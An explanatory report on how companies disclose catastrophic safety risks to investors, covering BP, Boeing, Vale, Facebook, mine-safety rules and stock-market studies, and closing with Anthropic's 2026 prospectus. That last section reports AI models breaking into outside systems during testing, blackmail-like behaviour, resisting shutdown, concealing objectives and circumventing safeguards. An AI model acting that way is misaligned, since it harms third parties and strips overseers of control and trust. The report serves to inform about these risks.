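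On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Vale, which owned the dam, had said in its sustainability reports that it followed the strictest international practices and that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. The SEC sued Vale, whose shares trade in New York, in April 2022.

The certificates existed, so the second claim was narrowly true, but the SEC alleged that Vale had obtained some of them dishonestly, by giving auditors unreliable data and dropping experts who would not approve the dam. Engineers judge a dam by its factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. For the type of failure that worried the experts at Brumadinho, the recommended minimum was 1.3, or 30 percent more strength than the load requires, but the firm that certified the dam in 2018 had calculated 1.09.

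Vale agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC dropped its claims of intentional fraud. The sum was about one day of Vale's 2022 earnings. The case is still a useful precedent for the other industries because it concerned statements made before the accident, many of them in sustainability reports, where chemical producers also put most of their process-safety figures. The rule against fraud applies to any public statement that investors are likely to use, whether or not the company files it with the SEC.

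An investor who read that the dam was "certified" would assume that an independent engineer had applied the normal standard and that the dam had passed. A company that knows otherwise can't rely on the certificate to defend its statement, just as BP couldn't rely on NOAA to defend its own.

### Warning of a risk that has already occurred

A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that security failures could lead to the misuse of its users' data and harm its business. By then it had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. When newspapers published the full story in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell about 18 percent in less than two weeks.

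Investors sued, arguing that "could" implied that no such thing had happened yet. Facebook's main answers were that readers understand a risk factor as a prediction, and that in early 2017 it had no reason to think the incident would still hurt its business. In 2023 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one that the claim could go ahead. It reasoned that the warning could mislead even if Facebook didn't yet know the business would suffer, because the misuse had already occurred.

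The Supreme Court agreed to review the San Francisco appeals court's decision and heard arguments in November 2024, but about two weeks later it dismissed the case without deciding it or explaining why. The ruling therefore stands in the western states that the San Francisco court covers, while the appeals court in Cincinnati has treated risk factors only as warnings about the future. The SEC had already taken the investors' side in a 2019 case, in which Facebook paid it $100 million without admitting or denying that it had presented a known misuse of data as hypothetical.

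A chemical producer clearly misleads investors if it warns that an explosion "could" interrupt production while its plant is still burning from one. The case is harder if a driller's blowout preventer failed a test three years ago and the driller has since replaced it. Facebook would have argued that the driller can leave out the old failure because it poses no continuing risk. An investor might reply that one failure in a fleet of 27 rigs is the best available evidence about the other 26. The safest wording states the event and then the risk, for example that a preventer failed a test in 2023, the company replaced it, and others could fail. Boeing did something like this after the door-plug accident, when it told investors which investigations had already begun.

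### Whether liability makes companies say less

Each of these companies would have faced less legal risk if it had said nothing. BP volunteered a flow rate for its leaking well, Boeing an opinion of the MAX, and Vale a sustainability report. Under the Supreme Court's Macquarie decision, investors cannot bring a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence. A lawyer could reasonably advise the next driller with a leaking well to report that it is "working to stop the flow" and leave out any number. In a related complaint, Facebook's supporters said that companies afraid to write that a risk "could" occur would overwhelm investors with lists of old incidents.

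The objection is partly right, but a company can be safe without giving up that much. Even without knowing the flow rate, BP could have written that the government's estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, that its own calculations ranged from about 1,000 to more than 100,000, and that nobody had measured the flow. All of this would have been true on 29 April. It would probably have hurt the share price, but investors would have had no false number to sue over.

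Companies also find it hard to stay silent in a crisis. Airlines, regulators and passengers wanted to know within days whether the MAX was safe, and Boeing would have lost customers by refusing to answer. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement at the time, said in *Remarks During News Conference About Enforcement Actions Against BP* that investors need accurate information most during a crisis. Silence can also be illegal, for example when a company leaves a required warning out of a prospectus.

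Investors would lose very little if companies cut back on vague praise, but they would lose more if companies stopped publishing figures that no rule requires, such as BP's counts of process-safety events or Transocean's injury rates. These cases suggest little legal risk for a company that honestly publishes a bad year's figures, but its lawyers may still notice that a competitor that publishes none faces even less. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring every company to publish the same measure.

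### A checklist from these cases

1. Before quoting an outside estimate, compare it with every internal one. If they differ, give the range (BP's flow rate).
2. Name someone to correct a published figure when new evidence contradicts it (BP's 6,100 barrels collected in a day).
3. When describing a safety programme, state which sites and contractors it doesn't cover (BP and the Deepwater Horizon).
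4. After an accident, don't quote only the helpful parts of an investigation, or call a product safe while fixing a known hazard in it (Boeing).
5. Replace "could happen" with "has happened" where that is true, and give the date (Facebook).
6. Before citing a certificate, find out what the auditor measured and whether the result met the usual standard (Vale).
7. Check any safety statistic against the original injury and inspection records before using it to support a general claim (Massey).

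## Whether these disclosures inform investors or improve safety

When a company's lawyers persuade it to publish less about safety, investors lose out only if they would have used the missing information. Researchers have tested whether investors use such information by comparing share prices after catastrophic accidents. They have also tested whether having to publish safety records makes companies safer, mainly in US mining, where listed companies have had to include safety violations in their SEC filings since 2010. The mining evidence is stronger, but it covers violations and injuries rather than catastrophes.

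### What happened to competitors' shares

When one company has a serious accident, investors may decide that its competitors are riskier than they thought, or expect stricter rules for the whole industry. To measure the effect, researchers compare a share's actual return with the return they would have predicted from the market that day:

$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - (\alpha + \beta \times \text{market return})$$

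Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a period before the accident. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, put Union Carbide's β at 1.08 and its α close to zero. If the market fell 1 percent and Union Carbide's shares fell 5 percent, their abnormal return would be about −3.9 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

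Kalra and colleagues compared Union Carbide with chemical companies that used similar substances and with others that didn't:

| Trading days, counted from the news on 4 December 1984 | Union Carbide | Similar producers | Other chemical companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day before to 3 days after | −25.7% | −1.9% | −1.2% |
| 1 day before to 10 days after | −31.3% | −2.8% | −1.4% |
| 2 days before to 20 days after | −25.7% | +1.1% | +0.2% |

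The competitors' early losses were small and only weakly significant, and they disappeared within a month. Investors apparently concluded that Bhopal would cost the other companies very little. We can learn almost nothing from that about whether those companies' plants were safe.

Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, found that other electric utilities suffered abnormal stock losses after the 1979 accident, especially those with nuclear plants or plans to build them. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* warns that cumulative abnormal returns like theirs may be misleading. For example, an accident may change a stock's β, its sensitivity to the market, which would make the predicted return wrong. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, examined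 utilities' β for this reason.

Insurers' shares did better than utilities' after the Three Mile Island accident. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns* (Davidson and Thornton, 1985) found no significant loss for shareholders of the companies in American Nuclear Insurers, the group that insured the plant. This may be because the group's policies limited the possible loss and many companies shared it.

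*The BP Oil Spill*, by Heflin and Wallace, has the clearest published figures of the Deepwater Horizon studies. It covers 162 oil and gas companies other than BP and adjusts for oil prices so that an ordinary price change would not look like an effect of the spill. Heflin and Wallace found no reliable loss for the whole group, but the 29 companies with deepwater operations in US waters lost 5.65 percent in the eight trading days after the explosion.

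Those 29 companies are much weaker evidence than 29 independent cases would be, because they all faced the same news in the same week. To check that the fall was unusual, Heflin and Wallace repeated the calculation for 39 eight-day periods before the spill, and none produced as strong a result. After 71 trading days, however, the average loss was 0.9 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero.

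Competitors' shares don't always fall after an accident. Heflin and Wallace cite a study by Patten and Nance, who found that other oil companies' shares rose after the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989. An accident can help competitors by reducing the affected company's output or raising the price of what they sell.

The stock market's reaction to Fukushima is particularly hard to interpret. Four days after the tsunami, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down, so a fall in German utilities' shares that week reflected income they were about to lose as well as any new fear of accidents at their own plants.

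### Whether companies that had disclosed more lost less

If investors use companies' disclosures, a company's share price should react differently to an accident depending on what the company had already disclosed. Blacconiere and Patten (1994) tested this in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, using the market's reaction to the Bhopal disaster. They scored the financial reports of chemical companies other than Union Carbide on five subjects, including environmental spending, regulation and lawsuits, and found that share prices fell less at companies with more extensive disclosures.

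Heflin and Wallace did something similar for the Deepwater Horizon. They gave each company one point for each of seven items in its last annual report before the spill, or for one item on its website:

- past spending on environmental protection
- planned spending on it
- an amount for environmental liabilities
- environmental lawsuits
- environmental regulation
- a disaster plan, or the laws that require one
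- a sustainability report

Among the 29 offshore companies, those at or below the median score lost about 8.2 percent in eight days, while those above it lost about 1.5 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, the difference of 6.7 percentage points would be $670 million.

Company size could explain part of this. Big companies tend to disclose more and may find it easier to pay for new safety equipment. When Heflin and Wallace controlled for revenue, each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with a loss about 2.5 percentage points smaller. When they used the logarithm of revenue, which reduces the influence of a few giant companies, the figure fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The result was stronger in some of their other calculations but generally disappeared when they controlled for the logarithm of total assets. Blacconiere and Patten's result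 also depended on how they measured size.

Better safety is another possible explanation. A company with good equipment and a tested disaster plan has more to write about, and investors may have known about the equipment from other sources. Heflin and Wallace interpret their result to mean that investors treated disclosure as a sign that a company was well prepared. If so, a badly prepared company could not protect its share price just by writing a longer report.

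Other data suggest that investors look beyond a company's own account, including to regulators' records that the company doesn't repeat. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* reports larger losses at utilities that relied heavily on nuclear power and were already in trouble with the NRC, and at those with reactors near cities. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* (Blacconiere and Northcut, 1997) found that when Congress tightened the law on cleaning up toxic waste in 1986, chemical companies lost more if EPA data showed greater exposure to cleanup costs. It also found some evidence that companies with more extensive disclosures lost less.

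The strongest challenge is a second study of the same spill, Garner and Lacina's (2019) *Environmental disclosures and changes in firm value*, which found that oil and gas companies with more environmental disclosure had worse returns. They suggest that riskier companies may disclose more because they have more risks to describe, or because they want to look responsible. They also measured returns over different periods from Heflin and Wallace, including the whole time from the explosion until the day after BP permanently sealed the well. With one accident and so few directly affected companies, the choice of period can apparently reverse the result.

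Both studies also measure something only loosely related to accident risk. A company could score seven out of seven on Heflin and Wallace's measure without disclosing its insurance limit or what a blowout might cost. Before the spill, 64 percent of the companies they studied mentioned a disaster plan or the laws that require one, but only 18 percent gave an amount for environmental liabilities. Afterwards, the companies mainly wrote more about their disaster plans.

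Venoco, a small oil producer, was more specific. After the spill, it told investors that its insurance policies generally provided up to $50 million for well control, cleanup and related damages, plus $250 million for claims by outsiders. These studies don't show whether a disclosure like Venoco's helps investors more than a general promise to be prepared. *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* offers a hint from another industry. It reports that when US cotton textile companies faced a new environmental standard, those that had given investors figures had smaller losses than those that had provided other kinds of information.

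### Why a large risk may barely move a share price

A disclosure can be important and still have no visible effect on the share price. Take the company from the first section, worth $20 billion, with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $50 billion accident. Suppose it reveals that the true chance is 2 in 10,000. Shareholders can lose at most the $20 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss rises by

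$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$20 \text{ billion} = \$2 \text{ million a year.}$$

If investors discount this at 7 percent a year forever, it is worth about $29 million today, or 0.14 percent of the company's value. Before Bhopal, Union Carbide's daily return typically differed from the prediction by about 1 percent. A researcher would almost certainly miss a 0.14 percent fall among movements that large, even though the company had just admitted that its plant was twice as dangerous.

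Shareholders' limited liability causes a bigger problem. If the company revealed instead that the accident would cost $500 billion, shareholders would still lose only their $20 billion, so they would have no direct reason to sell. But everyone else's expected loss would rise from $3 million to $48 million a year.

Even if Tokyo Electric's share price had fallen to zero on the first day, shareholders' losses would have equaled less than 15 percent of the government's later estimate of the Fukushima accident's cost.

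Share prices are a better guide to a disclosure's usefulness when the company can pay for the whole accident, as BP eventually did, because shareholders then bear most of the cost, less any tax relief. If an accident would bankrupt the company, a weak market reaction is poor evidence that a disclosure is useless, because lenders, neighbors and taxpayers may need it more than shareholders do.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

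In the 2017 published version of their study, Heflin and Wallace report that companies with poor environmental records disclosed more after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and that their environmental performance then improved. The added disclosure may not have caused the improvement, because the companies chose to disclose more, and the spill or the stricter rules that followed could have caused both changes. A law that requires only some companies to disclose provides a better test.

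Congress passed such a law in July 2010, three months after the explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet (2016), a Columbia University news site. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia had proposed that companies with other risky workplaces, such as oil rigs, also report serious safety problems to the SEC. The final provision, section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, covers only mines.

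Under the rules in the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), companies that operate US mines must report violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths in their regular filings. Mondaq (2012), a legal news service, lists the main items, which companies must give separately for each mine. They include:

- violations that could contribute significantly to a serious hazard
- failures to comply that regulators consider unwarrantable, meaning worse than ordinary carelessness
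- flagrant violations
- imminent danger orders, which require a company to withdraw workers from a dangerous area
- the dollar amount of proposed penalties

US companies must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order or a notice about a pattern of violations. The law firm Ogletree points out that a company must file even if the regulator withdraws the order during those four days.

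The main safety data were already public. Every mine operator, listed or not, reports to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which publishes the records on its website. The new law made companies registered with the SEC repeat the information where investors would see it.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after the law, to isolate the effect of repeating already public safety information in financial reports. *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* (Woody) reports 151 registered owners.

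The comparison group matters because attention to safety increased at all mines after Upper Big Branch. Suppose both groups started with 10 citations per 100 hours of inspection. If the rate fell to 8.0 at unregistered mines and 7.1 at registered ones, the estimated effect of the disclosure rule would be

$$\frac{7.1}{8.0} - 1 \approx -11 \text{ percent,}$$

because the fall to 8.0 would probably have happened anyway. The real study's estimate was also about 11 percent fewer citations per inspection hour. Injuries fell by 13 percent, and productivity by 0.9 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

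As a rough example, a mine with 1,000 workers would need about nine more to keep its output unchanged. If it had 25 injuries a year, close to the US mining average at the time, a 13 percent reduction would prevent about three of them. Whether that justifies the wages of nine workers depends on how serious the injuries are, though preventing even one explosion would justify them.

### Why repeating public data could have an effect

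Christensen and colleagues think investors became more aware of safety problems. Many investors probably never visited MSHA's website, or found its data hard to use, but they read SEC filings routinely. When companies reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted most strongly.

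*Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, reports that share prices also fell, by an average of 0.39 percent around the disclosure of an imminent danger order. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $3.9 million, while the usual maximum fine for one violation was then $70,000. The later version instead reports that the median reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative when a citation appeared on both Form 8-K and the website than when it appeared on the website alone. The difference suggests that the size of the reaction depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

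The rule could also improve safety even if no investor read the disclosures, by making executives more aware of violations. Headquarters has to collect the violations from every mine, and the chief executive has to certify the annual report that includes them. An executive who might never have opened MSHA's website would find it hard to ignore violations listed in a report they have to sign.

If either explanation is right, other industries could benefit from repeating public records in their annual reports. Like the mine records before 2010, the NRC's reactor indicators and the accident histories in the EPA's database are open to anyone, but few shareholders will look them up. Copying them into annual reports would cost little, since the companies already have the data.

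### How far to trust the mining results

The estimated reductions in citations and injuries changed little as the study developed, and both were about 10 percent in the earlier version. In a 2016 version, Christensen and colleagues called the evidence for lower productivity only "suggestive", so the drop in productivity is less certain than the improvement in safety.

The largest doubt is about the comparison group, because companies registered with the SEC tend to be bigger, and Massey was one of them. Managers at other big listed companies may have improved safety because they feared a similar disaster or because regulators and journalists were watching them more closely. The law took effect so soon after the explosion that its effect is hard to separate completely from these other causes.

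Operators also report injuries themselves, so some of the 13 percent fall could be due to underreporting. Citations are harder to manipulate because government inspectors write them. They are also more relevant to catastrophes, since inspectors look for problems that can lead to explosions, such as poor ventilation and accumulated coal dust. Fewer citations are therefore better evidence of process safety than fewer injuries, although the study can't show that the rule prevented a disaster.

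Later researchers have questioned whether investors react at all. In *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, Awuah-Offei et al. (2020) compared a mining company's returns with those of a similar company and found no significant difference when the first company published its regular safety disclosures. They called the result preliminary. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* reports the same result for coal mining companies more broadly. It also reports limited evidence that share prices fall after accidents that kill several people, and no evidence that they fall after most accidents that kill one person.

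These findings weaken the case for investor pressure but don't contradict the fall in citations. A quarterly report can appear months after a violation, when investors may already know about it, whereas a Form 8-K comes within days. Investors could therefore react to fresh news of a serious danger and still ignore the quarterly tables.

The rule's critics also question whether securities law is the right tool. Woody argues that the rule stretches the concept of materiality by requiring companies to report violations that may be too small to affect an investor's decision, and that it can't make mining as a whole safe while it leaves out so many owners. Hans Christensen, who led the mining study, warns in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022) that listed companies may stop operating the most dangerous mines and leave them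 to private or foreign owners outside the SEC's rules. Listed companies' safety records would then improve while the same miners faced the same or greater risks.

A disclosure rule for listed companies could also leave out some chemical plants. TPC had been privately owned for seven years when its Port Neches plant exploded, so the rule would not have covered it.

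## What AI developers tell investors now

Until 2026, most frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were either private or part of a much larger company. Like TPC, the private ones had no public shareholders to warn. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first step towards selling shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

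Anthropic revised the prospectus before the sale in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. The SEC declared the registration effective the next day, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Section 11's strict liability for prospectuses applies to these warnings.

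Anthropic ticked the box for a non-accelerated filer on the cover, as newly listed companies normally do. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, Anthropic could leave risk factors out of its annual reports until about 2031. The prospectus might then remain its fullest account of these risks for years.

### The dangers Anthropic describes

In its prospectus, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic thinks the danger is greatest if someone misuses, copies or weaponizes such systems, or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy.

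The company gives several ways in which things could go wrong:

- AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", for example because their developers specified a goal badly or because the systems try to preserve themselves.
- Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic warns that misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models.
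- A flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound, in ways that are hard to detect. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes this passage.
- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- Criminals could use the models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. The most capable models already have abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons.

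Westlake lists explosions and toxic releases in its risk factors but doesn't explain what might cause them. Anthropic explains the causes of its own risks in some detail, but none of these passages gives the probability or cost of an accident.

An accident at another company could also hurt Anthropic, which warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Constellation's shareholders are exposed to competitors' accidents too, but they can look up the most their company would owe the nuclear pool. AI developers have no such pool, and there is no published figure for what a backlash would cost them.

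In October, Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred". Its published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets extra requirements if AI starts to speed up the company's research dramatically. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that in November, within a week of the first warning, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of such progress. The amended warning is more useful than most risk factors because it includes a specific threshold and a rough idea of when the company expects to reach it. But Anthropic wrote the definition and makes the estimates, so investors can't check how close the company is to the threshold.

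Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. If that risk were spread evenly over 30 years, the yearly chance at the lower end would be

$$1 - 0.90^{1/30} \approx 0.35 \text{ percent,}$$

and at the upper end about 0.95 percent. That is 35 to 95 times the 1-in-10,000 chance in the first section's example of a hazardous plant. Amodei's estimate covers everyone's AI, and Anthropic might cause none of the harm, but on any reading of the courts' test a risk this large is material.

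Investors can do little with information about the risk of human extinction, though, because someone who sold Anthropic's shares and bought Westlake's would lose just as much if humanity died out. A smaller catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that costs $50 billion, matters more for choosing between shares, because Anthropic could lose most of its value while other companies survived. Investors would need to know how likely such a catastrophe is and how much of the cost Anthropic would have to pay.

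### Incidents that had already happened

Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. Mills (2026) describes one of the incidents from the prospectus in the Axios article *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then changed the system's settings, collected more login details and viewed one person's private data.

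Anthropic reported no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks or tried to avoid oversight. This is reassuring about the models' motives, but less so about the safety of the tests. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing its assigned task has still done harm, and the people who set up the test have failed to contain it. Engineers at an oil refinery would treat such a failure as a process-safety failure, whatever the operator had intended.

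Anthropic also acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". By disclosing that this has already happened, Anthropic avoids the omission that Facebook's investors sued over.

Few companies in the older industries tell investors this much about accidents that did little damage. Oil companies mostly don't publish their near misses, and Boeing mentions its production indicators without giving their values. Anthropic had already discussed some of its models' bad behavior in public, which made it easier to include in the prospectus and riskier to leave out.

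Still, an investor can't calculate an accident rate from the four models without knowing how many tests Anthropic ran. If each model accounted for one break-in, the rate would be 2 percent in 200 tests but 0.002 percent in 200,000. The trend matters even more, since the company expects its models to become more capable and harder to monitor. Investors would need the previous year's number to see it, because four models would be an improvement from ten but a worsening from zero.

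### Who would pay

Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Capacity is the most that insurers can afford to risk on one event. The warning, as Nolan quotes it, gives no policy limit, deductible or list of exclusions. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) adds that the company's current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage". Investors therefore learn that the insurance could run out, but not whether that would happen at $100 million or $10 billion in losses.

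The first half of the warning would be true of most hazardous industries. Insurers will sell at most $500 million of liability cover for a US nuclear site, and Transocean has $750 million for its whole fleet. The second half is much stronger but also plausible. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital, which they also need for hurricanes and earthquakes. An accident that cost as much as Fukushima, about $156 billion, would strain the industry, and a trillion-dollar accident would exceed the reinsurers' entire capital.

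Anthropic has already had one loss that its insurance didn't fully cover. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly pirated to train its models. That October, the news site Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) confirms from the prospectus that insurance did not pay for all of it.

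The settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful, so the company could in theory have owed

$$480{,}000 \times \$150{,}000 = \$72 \text{ billion,}$$

more than twice the $32 billion it had raised from investors by then. In court, its lawyers had called the possible damages "potentially business-threatening", according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Nobody died and nothing exploded. A company that trains one model on millions of works, or sells it to millions of users, can run up an enormous bill through many small and similar claims.

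Anthropic could face such a bill because of its promises to customers. Sellers reports that it has given indemnities with no cap. Its standard business terms, for example, promise to defend customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of Claude. Under Transocean's main indemnity, by contrast, the customer protects the driller. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that each brought in over $1 million a year. If a court ruling exposed each of them to a $10 million claim that Anthropic had to cover, the total would be more than $19 billion.

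No US statute caps an AI developer's liability for an accident as the Price-Anderson Act does for a reactor owner. Once insurance runs out, compensation is limited by what the developer can pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the offering. Anthropic raised another $79 billion, before fees, by selling shares in the offering. On paper, it could cover the cost of an accident like Fukushima, which Tokyo Electric could not do.

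But Anthropic has already promised most of its future income. Rijo reports commitments of about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. If an accident halved that revenue, because customers left or a regulator took a model off the market, the remaining $34 billion would fall $11 billion short of those payments, before salaries or any compensation to victims.

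Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills notes Anthropic's warning that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Boeing lost far more cash from the 737 MAX grounding than it paid to victims' families. Anthropic could likewise lose far more from disruption to its business than from compensating victims, and an investor can estimate the disruption loss reasonably well from the accounts.

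| Fact about a catastrophe | Anthropic's prospectus | Closest example in another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Models acting on their own; help with weapons and cyberattacks | Westlake lists explosions and toxic releases |
| Actual incident | Four models' unauthorized access to outside systems | Boeing describes the 737-9 grounding |
| Insurance amount | None in the warning on catastrophic incidents | Transocean: $750 million |
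| Legal limit | No statute sets one | Constellation: $16.3 billion per incident |
| Limit on indemnities | None | Transocean has limits in some contracts, without amounts |

### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers began to withdraw from AI risks about a year before the prospectus. In November 2025 the technology news site Futurism reported that insurers had asked for permission to exclude AI claims from their policies. AIG, one of those insurers, said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time". Dennis Bertram, who runs European cyber insurance at the specialist insurer Mosaic, called AI "too much of a black box". From January 2026, US insurers could also use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry, to exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover.

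State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for the exclusions by April 2026, according to a press report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in American business, and that they currently regulate by refusing cover instead of setting safety standards. That may overstate insurers' influence, since companies have kept adopting AI quickly without the cover.

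Insurers worry most that AI losses could all happen together. They can insure thousands of factories because the factories rarely burn down on the same day, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect all its customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in calculating premiums.

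These exclusions could increase Anthropic's exposure. A business whose insurer won't pay for damage caused by AI has more reason to demand compensation from the model's developer. If Anthropic has promised that customer an uncapped indemnity for the claim, Anthropic's shareholders bear the loss instead of the customer's insurer.

A few specialists now sell the cover that ordinary insurers leave out. They typically test a company's AI system before insuring it against particular failures, such as wrong answers or harmful actions by an AI agent. By early 2026, these policies generally had limits of $25 million to $50 million. That could be enough for a business whose customer-service chatbot mistakenly offers refunds, but Anthropic's copyright settlement was 30 times the higher limit.

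AI developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurer that they own, as BP and Transocean do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discussed setting one up, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. The company said that it had insurance but no captive. One large claim can use up a captive's funds and leave the parent company to pay the rest.

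Semafor describes cyber insurance as a hopeful precedent. Insurers lost heavily on it in the 2010s, then raised premiums, narrowed the cover and built better models of the risk. As claims accumulate, cover for everyday AI errors could develop in the same way. The precedent is less helpful for catastrophes, because insurers can't wait for several to happen before working out the right price. In Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market*, the chief executive of the insurer Arch says that Anthropic's Mythos model could also make cyber losses faster, larger and more systemic, though the business may remain viable.

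The insurance trade press gave the prospectus a lot of attention. In Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (2026), the head of cyber insurance at Liberty treats the warning as a signal to the market. Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* also presents it as a message to insurers. The warning matters to insurers that cover Anthropic's customers because it shows that the developer itself doubts the industry could pay. Insurers that want to exclude AI can also cite the passage in support.

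### Other AI developers

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its 2026 filing to risk factors, according to Ortutay. That is about 15 percent, compared with 28 percent for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the page counts include the usual warnings about key staff and competition, and SpaceX's filing also covers rockets and satellites.

The large listed technology companies have warned about AI for longer, but in more general terms. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, Microsoft told investors that inadequate AI practices, its own or other companies', could lead to incidents that harm individuals, customers or society. Alphabet, which owns Google, warned for the same year that its AI tools could have unintended effects on human rights, privacy and jobs. Investors could not tell from either warning whether the company meant a biased hiring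 tool or an attack on the power grid. Both companies earn most of their money from other products, so they can more easily argue that AI accidents are one risk among many.

OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to publish risk factors. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Investors in Anthropic would find a figure like that useful, even a disputed one.

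### How critics read the prospectus

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. The disclosed incidents support this description, as does Anthropic's admission that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, while its success depends on having the best models. Few companies tell investors so directly that safety and profit may conflict. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes a related warning that extra safety testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position.

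But a careful lawyer would also recommend candor. Anthropic's executives had been talking about these dangers for years, so a prospectus that omitted them would have invited a lawsuit after the first serious accident. The company warns, though, that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic was evasive. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it downplays the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The wording supports his complaint, because "Concerns have been raised" would be true even if Anthropic thought the concerns were foolish. The sentence is also much weaker than Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent.

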